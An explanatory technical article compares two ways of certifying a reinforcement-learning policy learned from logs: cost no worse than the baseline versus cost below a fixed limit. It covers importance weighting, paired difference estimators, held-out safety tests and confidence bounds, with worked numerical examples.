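# Certifying a New Policy from Logs: Cost No Worse than the Baseline versus Cost Below a Fixed Limit

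## The two constraints and what it means to certify them

In offline reinforcement learning, also called batch reinforcement learning, a computer learns a rule for making sequences of decisions from a fixed set of past records. The records come from a rule already in use, such as a hospital's dosing practice or a company's method of choosing advertisements. The new rule may do better than the old one, but it may also do more harm or spend more money, so the people who must approve it often want a statistical guarantee about its cost before they put it to use. The guarantee can be that the new rule costs no more than the old one, within a stated margin, or that it costs no more than a number chosen in advance, such as a budget or a regulator's limit. It is not obvious which is easier to obtain from the same records.

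### Decisions, costs and logs

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a state s, the decision-maker takes an action a, and chance picks the next state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. Each step also brings a reward r, which the designer wants high, and a cost c, which the designer wants low. A policy, written π, assigns a probability to each action in each state. One run of a policy leaves a trajectory: the states, actions, rewards and costs in the order they came. The cost of a policy is the expected total over such a run,

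J_c(π) = E[c_0 + γ c_1 + γ² c_2 + …],

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less. (Some work, such as *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), drops the discount and adds up the costs over a fixed number of steps.) J_c is an average over runs, so a policy with an acceptable J_c can still have individual runs that go badly.

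*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) includes a simulated medical case that illustrates these terms. The policy is a bolus calculator, which sets how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes injects before a meal. One trajectory is one day. The injection is meant to prevent high blood sugar, and the cost measures how much low blood sugar occurred that day, with especially large penalties for dangerously low levels.

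The policy that produced the logs is the baseline policy, or behavior policy, written π_b. Theorists often assume that the analyst knows its action probabilities. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) makes this assumption but notes that others have proved similar bounds for an estimated baseline. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) treats the behavior policy as unknown.

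We could learn J_c(π) for a new policy by running it and adding up the costs, but running a bad policy can be expensive or dangerous. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives this reason for bounding a policy's performance from trajectories of other policies. In some settings, a bad update also stays in force for a long time. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) points to crop management and clinical tests, where the result of a treatment appears only after several years, and to software that runs on many separate devices and cannot be patched quickly.

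### The formulas

The baseline-relative constraint is

J_c(π) ≤ J_c(π_b) + ζ,

where the tolerance ζ is the excess over the baseline's cost that the guarantee still permits. The fixed-limit constraint is

J_c(π) ≤ L,

where L is a number chosen in advance. Papers on offline learning usually write κ for it, and some call it an absolute threshold.

Logs are a random sample, so no procedure can promise either inequality with certainty. Writing π̂ for the policy that the procedure returns, the statements one can hope to establish are

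Pr[J_c(π̂) ≤ J_c(π_b) + ζ] ≥ 1 − δ and Pr[J_c(π̂) ≤ L] ≥ 1 − δ.

The failure probability δ, often 0.05, is the largest permitted chance that the procedure returns a policy that breaks its constraint. This chance has two interpretations in the literature. In the 2019 framework of Thomas and colleagues, only the data are random, so if one drew the logs afresh many times, the procedure would return such a policy in at most a fraction δ of the draws. Laroche and colleagues start from a Bayesian criterion, which treats the logs as fixed and the environment that produced them as uncertain. Either interpretation can apply to either constraint.

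The first constraint becomes the second when L = J_c(π_b) + ζ. The analyst doesn't know J_c(π_b), so they must estimate the threshold from the logs. This is the easy part, because the logs are runs of π_b and their average cost estimates J_c(π_b) directly. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that bounds the error of an average of bounded quantities, gives the margin. For 1,000 independent trajectories whose costs lie between 0 and 100, the baseline's true cost is, with 95% confidence, no more than about 3.9 below the logged average. If that average is 30, a cautious analyst uses 26.1 + ζ as the threshold.

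Published methods often blur the two constraints. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) lets the user choose any lower bound on performance, which is a fixed limit in form, but all its experiments set that bound to an estimate of the initial policy's performance. One of Satija and colleagues' two methods also uses the baseline's empirical return as its threshold. A guarantee against such an estimate is strictly a fixed-limit guarantee, with L set from the data. It becomes a baseline-relative guarantee only if it also includes a margin for error in the estimate.

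The constraints also differ in whether some policy is guaranteed to satisfy them. The baseline meets its own relative constraint for any ζ ≥ 0, so at least one policy is always acceptable, whereas a fixed limit may rule out every policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes the feasibility problem as finding out whether any policy meets the limits, including policies that randomize and use the whole history of the run. Chemingui and colleagues assume that some policy in their class is strictly safe (Slater's condition).

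Neither constraint implies the other. Suppose ζ = 0 and L = 10. If the baseline has cost 14, a new policy with cost 12 improves on the baseline but exceeds the limit. If the baseline has cost 6, a new policy with cost 8 is within the limit but worse than the baseline. If both thresholds were known, meeting the lower one would be enough to satisfy both constraints. In practice, J_c(π_b) has to be estimated, with some error, and when it is close to L the logs may not be enough to tell which threshold is lower.

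### Certificates and penalties

A certificate is a guarantee, computed from the logs, that a constraint holds with probability at least 1 − δ under stated assumptions. In the 2019 framework, the general form is Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ. Here D is the data, a is the learning procedure, a(D) is the policy it outputs, and g measures undesirable behavior, with positive values violating the constraint. For a fixed limit, g is J_c(π) − L, and for the relative constraint it is J_c(π) − J_c(π_b) − ζ. Thomas and colleagues' reinforcement learning procedure uses the relative version with ζ = 0. They call procedures of this design Seldonian.

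If a Seldonian procedure cannot certify any candidate policy, it returns "no solution found", and a fallback, normally the baseline, stays in use. This output never counts as a violation, so a procedure that always returned it would have a violation rate of zero. A low violation rate therefore means little unless we also know how often the procedure returns a new policy.

The guarantee also depends on the stated assumptions. The 2015 method of Thomas and colleagues requires that the starting states, transitions and rewards follow the same distributions in future as they did in the logs. If those distributions drift, the guarantee is only approximate. In the same paper, "safe" describes confidence in a policy given the data, so a policy called safe may still perform worse than required.

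Much of the work on safe offline learning trains policies with a cost penalty, which is weaker than certifying them. The usual method subtracts a multiple λ of the cost from the reward, raising λ during training when the estimated cost exceeds L and lowering it when the estimate is below L. The estimated cost should end up close to L, but it comes from a finite sample and the method does not bound its error, so the true cost may be above or below L. Chemingui and colleagues add that such training is unstable in practice and may oscillate or settle on policies so cautious that they earn almost no reward. They prove that their own replacement comes close to the best balance of reward and cost. However, the gap in their theorem includes an estimation error that depends on how well the logs cover the optimal policy, and they do not calculate that error from the data. The theorem therefore implies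 that more data help, but it cannot be used to check whether a particular policy obeys the limit.

In the diabetes simulation, Thomas and colleagues gave a conventional learning method a reward that already penalized low blood sugar, and it still often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common. Their certified procedure did so in none of 200 trials. They present the simulation only as a proof of principle, but it is enough to show that a penalty is not a substitute for a certificate.

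Limiting how far the new policy diverges from the behavior policy does not certify J_c(π), because a small change in action probabilities can still raise the cost. Many offline methods impose such a limit alongside the cost limit, as in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026). A certificate on the cost of selected logs does not by itself certify J_c(π) either. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) includes a certificate that the mean cost of a selected part of the logs is within a budget. Extending it to the policy that imitates the selection requires adding 2T²·c_max·ε, where T is the number of steps, c_max the largest cost of a step and ε the average imitation error. With 100 steps, costs of at most 1 per step and an error of 1%, the added term is 200, twice the highest cost that any run could have. The paper acknowledges that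 the bound is far too loose to use.

### Importance weights and coverage

One common method for estimating the cost of a policy that nobody has run is to reweight the baseline's logged trajectories. A trajectory's importance weight is the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the baseline, or the product of π(a_t|s_t) / π_b(a_t|s_t) over all steps t. Suppose the baseline gives the higher of two insulin doses with probability 0.2 and the new policy gives it with probability 0.6. A logged high-dose decision then has weight 0.6/0.2 = 3, and a low-dose decision has weight 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

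We can estimate the new policy's cost by multiplying each trajectory's cost by its weight and averaging the results. This estimate is correct on average, but its variance can be high. Each high-dose decision multiplies the weight by 3, so ten in a row give a weight of 59,049, and one such trajectory can outweigh thousands of others. Every weight is 1 for the baseline, so its cost is much easier to estimate than another policy's.

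Reweighting can use only the states and actions that appear in the logs. Coverage is how well the logs represent the states and actions that a given policy would visit. Suppose the baseline never gives a dose above 8 units, so 10,000 logged days include none. If a new policy gives 10 units on one day in five, the logs contain no data on that dose, and more logs from the same baseline would not help.

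Poor coverage also biases the estimate. Thomas and colleagues note that importance sampling underestimates a policy's return when the policy takes actions that the baseline never takes. This error is conservative for a reward, but for a cost entered as a positive number it makes the policy's cost look lower than it is. The analyst should therefore bound the amount by which the cost falls short of its maximum, because underestimating that amount overestimates the cost.

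Some theorems measure coverage with a single number, the concentrability coefficient, which bounds how much more often any policy could visit a state-action pair than the baseline does. Satija and colleagues object that nobody knows how to estimate this number tractably and that it can be infinite. Chemingui and colleagues observe that it does not depend on the reward function. It also does not depend on the threshold, so for a given candidate policy, coverage is the same problem under both constraints. A designer can reduce the problem by keeping candidates close to the baseline, but under a fixed limit this helps only if the baseline's cost is below L or not far above it.

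### Where the two constraints come from

The fixed limit comes from control engineering. In *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Altman (1999) studied a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, that minimizes one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others. The classical problem gives the transition probabilities, so nothing has to be estimated and the difficulty is computing a good policy. Offline safe learning kept this formulation but replaced the known probabilities with logs. Satija and colleagues see the need to know the right thresholds beforehand as the framework's major limitation.

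The relative constraint belongs to safe policy improvement, which means using logs to learn a policy that, with high probability, is no worse than the baseline, up to a tolerance. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) traces one branch back to robust Markov decision processes, where the analyst picks the policy with the best worst case across all environments that are plausible given the data. Later work compared the policy's performance with the baseline's in each plausible environment. Baseline bootstrapping, which Laroche and colleagues first circulated in 2017 and published in 2019, made the approach tractable by copying the baseline's action probabilities wherever the logs hold too few examples. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) allows small departures from the baseline even there, and the 2021 multi-objective form compares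 the policy with the baseline on several rewards and costs at once. The other branch, high-confidence policy improvement, relies on importance weights, and Laroche and colleagues trace it to several papers published between 2013 and 2015.

The two traditions use different terms but are related. Satija and colleagues remark that adding a bound on the new policy's difference from the baseline to a bound on the baseline's own value also certifies any fixed limit that is loose enough. If the limit is tighter, the procedure returns "no solution found".

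### What "easier to certify" means

One constraint is easier to certify than the other if certifying it requires fewer logs or weaker assumptions, or if a policy that can pass is more often available. The same constraint can be easier by one of these criteria and harder by another.

The number of logs needed depends heavily on slack, the distance between a policy's true cost and the threshold it must meet, because the estimate's error has to shrink below the slack before a test can succeed. If a new policy has a cost of 8, the limit is 10, the baseline's cost is 8.5 and ζ = 0, the slack is 2 against the limit and 0.5 against the baseline. Errors usually shrink with the square root of the number of trajectories, so the relative constraint would need sixteen times as many logs if the errors were equally large in both cases. The errors may differ, because the difference between two costs may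 be easier or harder to estimate than one cost alone. With a baseline cost of 14, the slack against the baseline would be 6, larger than the slack against the limit.

A method may assume exact knowledge of π_b, a finite concentrability coefficient, or a small set of discrete states. A guarantee that needs few logs but depends on assumptions nobody can check is less reliable than its δ suggests.

The relative constraint has a built-in advantage on availability, because the baseline satisfies it without any data. A useful comparison therefore counts only certified policies that differ from the baseline. Thomas and colleagues reported this count alongside the violation rate for the diabetes simulation, and their procedure could safely improve on the initial policy with between one and five months of data.

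## Estimating a cost difference versus estimating a cost

The number of logs that a certificate needs depends on both the slack and the noise in the estimate, which varies with the quantity being estimated. A fixed limit requires an estimate of the new policy's cost, whereas a baseline-relative constraint requires only an estimate of the difference between the two policies' costs. When the policies are similar, the same logs usually give a much more precise estimate of this difference than of the new policy's cost.

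### Two estimates from the same logs

Let C be the cost of one logged record and w its importance weight. A record is a whole trajectory, or a single decision if decisions don't affect one another. The average of wC estimates the new policy's cost. For a single decision in which action a has expected cost c(a),

E[wC] = Σ_a π_b(a) · (π(a)/π_b(a)) · c(a) = Σ_a π(a) c(a) = J_c(π).

The average of C estimates J_c(π_b). Subtracting it from the average of wC gives the average of (w − 1)C, which estimates J_c(π) − J_c(π_b). If both policies give the logged action the same probability, then w = 1 and the record adds nothing to this estimate, whatever its cost.

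The variance of the difference per record is

Var((w − 1)C) = Var(wC) + Var(C) − 2Cov(wC, C).

When w is close to 1, wC and C are almost the same number on every record. Their covariance is then nearly as large as their variances, and the right-hand side almost cancels. Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, use this decomposition for recommender systems, where a company usually wants to know whether a new system beats the one in production. The difference is less noisy than the new policy's own value when

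Var(C) < 2Cov(wC, C).

Their general setting has a new policy, a production policy, and a third policy that adds randomness and collects the logs. They point out that when the production policy also collects the logs, as with baseline logs, the task reduces to ordinary off-policy estimation with the average logged reward subtracted. This subtraction doesn't change how candidates rank, since it shifts them all by the same amount, but it matters for a certificate because the threshold also moves and part of the sampling error cancels.

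The condition becomes very simple for a yes/no cost, where C is 1 if the harm occurred and 0 if it did not. Then C² = C, so E[wC · C] = J_c(π), and

Cov(wC, C) = J_c(π)(1 − J_c(π_b)) and Var(C) = J_c(π_b)(1 − J_c(π_b)).

Putting these into the condition and dividing by 1 − J_c(π_b) leaves

J_c(π) > J_c(π_b)/2.

So for a yes/no cost, the estimate of the difference is less noisy than the estimate of the new policy's cost, unless the new policy cuts the rate of harm to half the baseline's rate or less. The gain may still be small. If the weights vary a great deal, Var(wC) is much larger than the other two terms, and both estimates are about equally noisy.

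### A two-action example

Suppose the baseline takes action 1 with probability 0.9 and action 2 with probability 0.1, and the new policy takes them with probabilities 0.85 and 0.15. Action 1 leads to a cost of 1 with probability 0.2, and action 2 does so with probability 0.1. The baseline's expected cost is then 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.190, and the new policy's is 0.185.

The weights are 0.85/0.9 = 0.944 for action 1 and 0.15/0.1 = 1.5 for action 2. The standard deviation per record is 0.386 for wC and 0.055 for (w − 1)C. The correlation between wC and C is 0.99, so subtracting C from wC removes most of the noise.

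A standard one-sided 95% upper bound is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors. On average, this bound reaches the threshold when the number of records is (1.645 × standard deviation / slack)². For "no worse than the baseline" with ζ = 0, the slack is 0.005, which requires about 330 records. A fixed limit of 0.19 has the same slack but requires about 16,100 records because the standard deviation is larger. For a fixed limit of 0.25, the slack is 0.065 and 95 records are enough.

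The next table repeats the calculation for new policies that lie closer to the baseline or farther from it.

| Probability of action 2 under the new policy | Cost of the new policy | Records for "no worse than the baseline" | Records for a limit of 0.19 | Records for a limit of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.189 | 330 | 412,000 | 111 |
| 0.15 | 0.185 | 330 | 16,100 | 95 |
| 0.20 | 0.180 | 330 | 4,050 | 83 |
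| 0.50 | 0.150 | 330 | 480 | 77 |

The third column is constant because moving twice as much probability to action 2 doubles w − 1 on every record, which doubles both the true difference and its standard deviation. Under the limit of 0.19, a smaller change to the policy reduces the slack but barely changes the standard deviation, so the number of records needed grows very fast. The relative test therefore compares better with the fixed-limit test when the new policy is closer to the baseline. Raising the limit reduces the number of records the fixed-limit test needs, and for the policy in the second row the two tests need the same number when the limit is about 0.22.

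With these numbers of records, each test passes only about half the time. Each needs about 2.3 times as many records to pass 80% of the time.

The figure of 330 records also relies on a normal approximation that is doubtful at this sample size. About 33 of the 330 records contain action 2, and about 3 of those have a cost, yet those 3 account for over four-fifths of the variance. Logs that happen to contain too few of them make the new policy's cost look lower and more certain than it is. Hoeffding's inequality avoids the approximation, but it requires about 18,500 records for the relative test, 135,000 for the limit of 0.19 and 800 for the limit of 0.25. The relative test still needs fewer records than the equally tight limit of 0.19, but by a factor of 7 instead of 49.

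An analyst who knows the baseline's cost from another source can also use the less noisy difference to test the fixed limit. For example, a hospital may have many years of outcome totals but detailed records of each decision for only the last few months. If the totals give J_c(π_b) precisely and conditions haven't changed, then J_c(π) ≤ L is equivalent to J_c(π) − J_c(π_b) ≤ L − J_c(π_b). Certifying the limit of 0.19 would then take 330 records as well. This doesn't work if the detailed logs are the only source for the baseline's cost, because adding the average of C to the average of (w − 1)C gives the average of wC again.

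Pairing removes noise but not bias. *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes ride-hailing companies whose staff override the automated policy during storms and concerts, which the data do not record. Weights that ignore such overrides give a biased estimate of the new policy's cost. The baseline's logged average has no matching bias to cancel this one, so all of it passes into the difference. The bias also matters more for the difference, because the standard error is smaller. With 330 records, the standard error is 0.021 for the cost and 0.003 for the difference, so a bias of 0.005 is minor for the cost but exceeds the standard error of the difference.

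### Subtracting a constant from the cost

The average weight under the baseline is 1, so E[w − 1] = 0. The analyst can therefore subtract any constant β from every cost and average (w − 1)(C − β) without changing the expected result. A well-chosen β, which statisticians call an additive control variate, lowers the variance. That variance is E[(w − 1)²(C − β)²] minus the squared true difference, and setting its derivative with respect to β to zero gives

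β* = E[(w − 1)²C] / E[(w − 1)²].

Jeunen and Ustimenko derive the general version, for logs from any policy that covers the other two. β* is an average cost that gives more influence to records on which the two policies disagree more. In the two-action example it equals 0.11, close to the cost of action 2, where most of the disagreement lies. Using β* reduces the 330 records to about 290. The corresponding correction for the cost itself leaves the 16,100 practically unchanged, because it can only reduce the noise that comes from the weights. Most of the noise in wC comes from C, which varies even when every weight is 1.

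The choice of β also determines how the estimate treats actions that the baseline never takes. Suppose the new policy puts a share m of its probability on such actions. The average weight is then 1 − m, and the expected estimate is what it would be if each of those actions cost β. Setting β = 0 treats them as having zero cost, which is the bias that Thomas and colleagues warned about. If β is the highest possible cost, the estimate assumes the worst case for these actions.

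The worst-case choice is safe but requires more records. In the example, β = 1 raises the number needed from 330 to about 2,700 for the relative test, and from 16,100 to about 19,500 for the test against 0.19. The relative test's advantage therefore shrinks from a factor of about 49 to about 7. An analyst who knows π_b exactly can check whether m is zero, and if it is, β* is the better choice.

### Simulations of the paired estimators

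Jeunen and Ustimenko tested three paired estimators in simulations where they knew the true difference. The first averages the weighted differences. The second divides each policy's weighted sum by the sum of its weights instead of by the number of records. This usually lowers the variance, but the estimate is unbiased only in the limit of many records. The third uses the optimal control variate.

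For discrete actions, they used the Open Bandit Pipeline, an open-source simulator of recommendation logs, with 5, 10 or 15 actions. The logging policies ranged from fairly random to fairly concentrated, and the test sets contained 800 to 1.6 million records. They trained two new policies, one using logistic regression and one using a random forest, and measured how often each method detected which was better. They repeated every setting 1,000 times. The paired methods performed significantly better overall, and the one with the optimal control variate had the smallest squared error, the narrowest intervals and the highest power.

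The second simulation had continuous actions, each a list of five numbers, such as a recommender's weights on several goals. Each policy drew these numbers from a normal distribution, centred at 0.475 for the logging policy, 0.5 for the production policy and 0.505 for the new policy. The reward was the average of the five numbers plus noise, so the new policy's true value was 0.005, or 1%, higher than the production policy's. Estimating each policy separately had zero power in every setting because the two intervals always overlapped. The paired estimators could detect the difference, and the second and third had smaller errors, narrower intervals and more power than the first.

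Part of this advantage comes from the rule for the unpaired methods, which counted a difference as significant only if two separate 95% intervals did not overlap. For two independent estimates with equal standard errors, that rule requires a gap 1.4 times as large as a proper test of the difference would. The rest comes from the covariance, which must have been very high in the second simulation because the production and new policies were so similar. Neither simulation used logs from either of the two policies being compared, so the results support the general principle more than they show the size of the gain with baseline logs.

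The paper also describes recommenders trained to maximize a lower bound on the improvement over production, and tests them on live users. It notes that such training favours policies with high covariance with the production policy. A designer who wants a relative certificate might welcome this, but it also steers the search away from large changes.

### Decisions in sequence

When one decision affects the next, the weights multiply over the steps, so a policy that is close to the baseline at every step can be far from it over the whole trajectory. In the two-action example, the weight of a single decision has a standard deviation of 0.17. If the same choice recurs independently 100 times, the weight of the trajectory has a standard deviation of 3.8. Then w − 1 is no longer small, and pairing may help little.

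We can avoid multiplying weights by estimating the transitions between states. Narang, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether learning only the differences between policies is enough in that case. The task is to find, with probability 1 − δ, a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best in a given set, using as few episodes as possible. They prove that differences are enough in contextual bandits, where each episode is one decision in a random context that the decision does not affect, but not in tabular reinforcement learning, where the states and actions are finite in number and actions influence later states.

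Their counterexample has two steps. The agent starts in state s1, takes one of three actions, and moves to s2, s3 or s4. The two policies take the same action in s1, and they reach s3 or s4 with probability at most 3ε. They differ only in those two rare states. The first policy takes the better action in s3 and the worse one in s4, and the second does the reverse. Only the better actions earn a reward. The first policy's value is therefore the reward in s3 times the probability of reaching s3, and the second's is the same product for s4.

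An explorer who may choose any action in s1 can visit s3 and s4 often and learn their rewards quickly. The difference-based measure of difficulty covers only this part of the problem. The first half of their Lemma 1 shows that this measure is at most 15, however small ε is. The second half shows that any successful algorithm needs at least (1/ε) · log(1/(2.4δ)) episodes on average, which is 212 for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The extra episodes are needed to learn how often the policies reach s3 and s4. These frequencies depend on the first step, where the policies agree, but they do not cancel out of the difference because they determine how much each later disagreement counts.

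A contextual bandit also has unknown context frequencies, but its explorer cannot make a rare context appear more often. Learning what the actions earn in that context therefore already takes at least as many episodes as learning how common it is. Narang and colleagues extend the result to longer problems in which actions do not affect the next state.

For the general case they show that differences almost suffice. It is enough to learn how one reference policy behaves and then how every other policy deviates from it. Their estimator counts how often the reference policy visits each state, and then uses estimated transition probabilities to calculate how the visits shift when another policy's actions replace the reference policy's. Leaving out constants and factors for the number of steps, the error is about

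√(Σ (φ_π − φ_ref)² / (K_μ φ_μ)) + √(U / K_ref).

Here φ is the probability that a policy reaches a given state and takes a given action, μ is the policy that collects the exploratory data, and K_μ and K_ref are the numbers of episodes from μ and from the reference policy. U is the mean squared effect of switching at one step from the reference policy's action to the new policy's, in states the reference policy visits. In the counterexample, the term from U adds about 6/ε to the measure of difficulty, or 600 for ε = 0.01. The corresponding measure for estimating each policy separately is at least 2/ε², or 20,000 for the same ε.

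When the logs come from the baseline, the baseline is the natural reference policy. The second error term is then easier, because the logs record which states the baseline visits. Narang and colleagues note that this term disappears if the reference policy has run for long enough. The first term is harder, because their bounds assume that the learner chooses μ to suit the comparison, but an analyst with old logs has to accept μ = π_b.

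In the three-action example, this can make the difference impossible to estimate. If the first policy is the baseline and the logs are its own, they contain no instance of the second policy's action in s3 or s4, so more data doesn't help. Suppose instead that the baseline takes that action 10% of the time in the rare states, and the new policy always takes it there. For ε = 0.01, the sum in the first term (before dividing by K_μ) is then up to 0.27, compared with at most 0.0015 under the best exploration, so the analyst may need 180 times as many episodes as someone who could choose the data. The difference is still easier to estimate than the new policy's value on its own, for which the same logs give a sum of about 1.27.

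In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) show how much the choice of logging policy can matter, even for single decisions. They simulated a recommender with 10,000 items and a target policy that picks evenly among the 10 best. In that simulation, 1,000 records from a policy that picked evenly among the 10 items with the highest noisy estimates were about as informative as 100,000 records from uniformly random choices. If the designer knows the target policy and the reward rates, the best logging policy takes each action in proportion to its probability under the target policy times the square root of its reward rate.

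That rule is for estimating one policy's value. For a difference in yes/no costs, the same argument replaces the target probability with the absolute gap between the two policies' probabilities. In the two-action example, the logs should contain action 1 about 59% of the time instead of 90%, and the relative test would need about 155 records instead of 330. The baseline's own logs are not far from ideal here because the baseline takes both actions reasonably often.

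### When the new policy is almost a copy

The low variance of the difference becomes a problem when the two policies are nearly identical. Working with ride-hailing data, Shi and colleagues construct an interval for the difference between two policies' values. They subtract each trajectory's contribution to one estimate from its contribution to the other, and compute the standard error from the spread of these differences. Their proof that the interval has the right coverage in large samples requires the variance of the difference to stay above zero. That variance is zero for identical policies, so the two policies must not be too similar.

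The usual interval assumes that the estimation error divided by the standard error follows a normal distribution. As the policies become more similar, both quantities shrink towards zero, and their ratio depends on the small errors that remain, such as those from a few rare records or a poorly fitted model. This is more dangerous when the policies are nearly equal than when they are identical. If they are identical, and the analyst knows π_b and uses importance weights, there is no harm because w − 1 is zero on every record and the estimate of zero is correct.

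Suppose the baseline takes action 2 with probability 0.001 and the new policy takes it with probability 0.0015. Action 1 has a cost of 1 in 20% of cases, as before, but action 2 now always has a cost of 1. The new policy's expected cost is therefore higher by 0.0004. With 330 records, there is a 72% chance that action 2 does not appear in the logs. Every record then has a weight just below 1, so the estimated difference is slightly negative with a tiny standard error, and the new policy passes the test as no worse than the baseline. The probability of wrongly passing a worse policy should be 5%, but here it is at least 72%. A fixed-limit test on the same logs may also miss action 2, but its standard error of about 0.02 is much larger than anything action 2 could add to the new policy's cost.

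The problem is harder if the analyst also has to estimate the baseline. In *Statistical Inference of the Value Function for Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-Horizon Settings*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) build an interval for the new policy's value minus the behavior policy's, and apply it to data from six people with type 1 diabetes. They fit a model of future rewards under each policy and a third model of the behavior policy's action probabilities, and the standard error combines the errors of all three. The interval may be invalid, they warn, if the behavior policy is already optimal and always takes the same action in a given state, because a learned policy then converges to the behavior policy and the leading error terms vanish.

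Both papers suggest setting a floor on the estimated standard deviation. The interval is valid if the floor shrinks more slowly than the amount of data raised to the power −1/6. Shi and colleagues acknowledge in the diabetes paper that the interval becomes conservative whenever the floor applies. The rate does not determine a floor for any particular dataset, but it is very slow. For 330 records, 330^(−1/6) is 0.38, which is about the standard deviation of the cost itself in the two-action example, so a floor that high would remove all of the relative test's advantage.

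A small positive tolerance ζ handles near-copies more directly. For a single decision with costs between 0 and 1, moving 0.0005 of probability from one action to another can raise the expected cost by at most 0.0005. If ζ is at least that large, the new policy meets the relative constraint regardless of action 2's cost, and the analyst can show this without logs. Over many steps, the bound is looser because one changed action can lead to different states for the rest of the run.

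## Safety tests on held-out logs

The calculations so far took the new policy as given. In practice, an algorithm uses the logs to choose it, and the policy with the lowest estimated cost looks good partly by chance. Suppose 100 candidates all have a true cost of 10, and the logs give independent estimates with a standard error of 1. The lowest estimate will be about 7.5. A test on the same logs would repeat this error, so the standard procedure holds some of the logs out of the search and uses them only for the test.

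### The procedure

Thomas and colleagues set out this procedure in 2015 as high-confidence policy improvement. In terms of costs, it has four steps:

1. Divide the logged trajectories into a small training set and a larger test set. Thomas and colleagues put one fifth of them in the training set.
2. Search the training set for a single candidate policy.
3. From the test set, compute an upper bound on the candidate's cost that holds with probability 1 − δ.
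4. Return the candidate if the bound meets the threshold. Otherwise return "no solution found".

The Seldonian framework, which Thomas and colleagues published in 2019, generally uses the same steps. An early version appeared as *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017).

The search in step 2 should look for a policy that can pass the test. For each policy it considers, the 2015 algorithm predicts the bound that the test set would give. If the predicted bound meets the threshold, the policy's score is its predicted performance. Otherwise, the score is the predicted bound. With few trajectories, the search tends to find a policy that looks excellent on the training set but fails the test. The general algorithm in the 2017 paper compensates for this by doubling the margin of error during the search.

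Let the test set contain n trajectories with costs C and weights w, and write mean(·) for the average over them. The test for a fixed limit is

mean(wC) + t · s(wC)/√n ≤ L,

and the test for the baseline-relative constraint is

mean((w − 1)C) + t · s((w − 1)C)/√n ≤ ζ.

Here s is the sample standard deviation of the quantity in brackets, and t comes from Student's t distribution. For δ = 0.05 and large n, t is about 1.645. An analyst who subtracts a constant β from the costs should choose β on the training set.

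If both constraints matter, the analyst can run both tests on the same test set, each at the full δ. A candidate that violates one constraint can be certified only if it passes the test for that constraint, which happens with probability at most δ. The multi-objective version by Satija and colleagues requires the new policy to match the baseline on each of d rewards and costs, and it runs each test at δ/d. With a single candidate, dividing δ by d is unnecessary, and for two objectives it requires about 40% more records.

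*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the procedure to language models. Its test is a fixed-limit test because it bounds the expected harmfulness of the candidate model's responses. A developer can generate and score new responses from a candidate model, whereas a hospital has to judge a new dosing policy from the old policy's records.

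A weaker guarantee would only require the cost to stay within the limit on average over repeated draws of the data. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes these expected-value bounds as tighter on average, but they permit occasional violations.

### Bounds with and without normality

Student's t relies on the normal approximation, which is doubtful when a few heavily weighted trajectories dominate. The empirical Bernstein bound avoids it and needs only a known range R for the quantity being averaged. Its margin is

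√(2 ln(2/δ) s²/n) + 7R ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

For δ = 0.05, the first term is about 1.65 times the t margin. The second term allows for rare extreme values that the sample may have missed. The table gives the number of records at which each test passes on average in the earlier two-action example. In that example, the new policy takes action 2 with probability 0.15 and the baseline takes it with probability 0.1.

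| Bound | No worse than the baseline | Limit of 0.19 | Limit of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's t | 330 | 16,100 | 95 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 2,430 | 49,000 | 590 |
| Hoeffding | 18,500 | 135,000 | 800 |

With the Bernstein bound, the relative test needs about one-twentieth as many records as the test against the equally tight fixed limit of 0.19. The advantage is smaller than with Student's t because the paired values have a small standard deviation but a fairly wide range, and the Bernstein bound depends on both.

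Researchers have mostly preferred the approximate bounds. Satija and colleagues tried a Bernstein bound, found the resulting policies very conservative, and used Student's t in all their experiments. They acknowledge that with this choice the failure rate could in theory exceed δ. In a regression example from the 2017 paper, a procedure with an exact bound needed around 500,000 data points to return a solution more than half the time, while the version using Student's t needed around 1,500.

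In their 2015 paper on policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues directly checked how often a 95% lower bound on the mean exceeds the true mean. They computed the bounds from samples of 20 to 2,000 values, drawn from a skewed distribution similar to that of importance-weighted returns. Over 100,000 trials, the Bernstein-type bound made no errors. The error rate for Student's t was below 5% with small samples and approached 5% as the sample grew. The rate for a bootstrap bound, which resamples the data 2,000 times to estimate how much the average varies, stayed near 5% at all sample sizes.

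Those results are for a lower bound on a reward, and they don't carry over to an upper bound on a cost. If a sample misses the rare large values, both its average and its standard deviation are too small. The low average is a cautious error in a lower bound on a reward, but it makes an upper bound on a cost too low. For the same skewed distribution, a standard correction for skewness gives a 95% upper t bound an error rate of about 8% with 20 values and 6% with 200.

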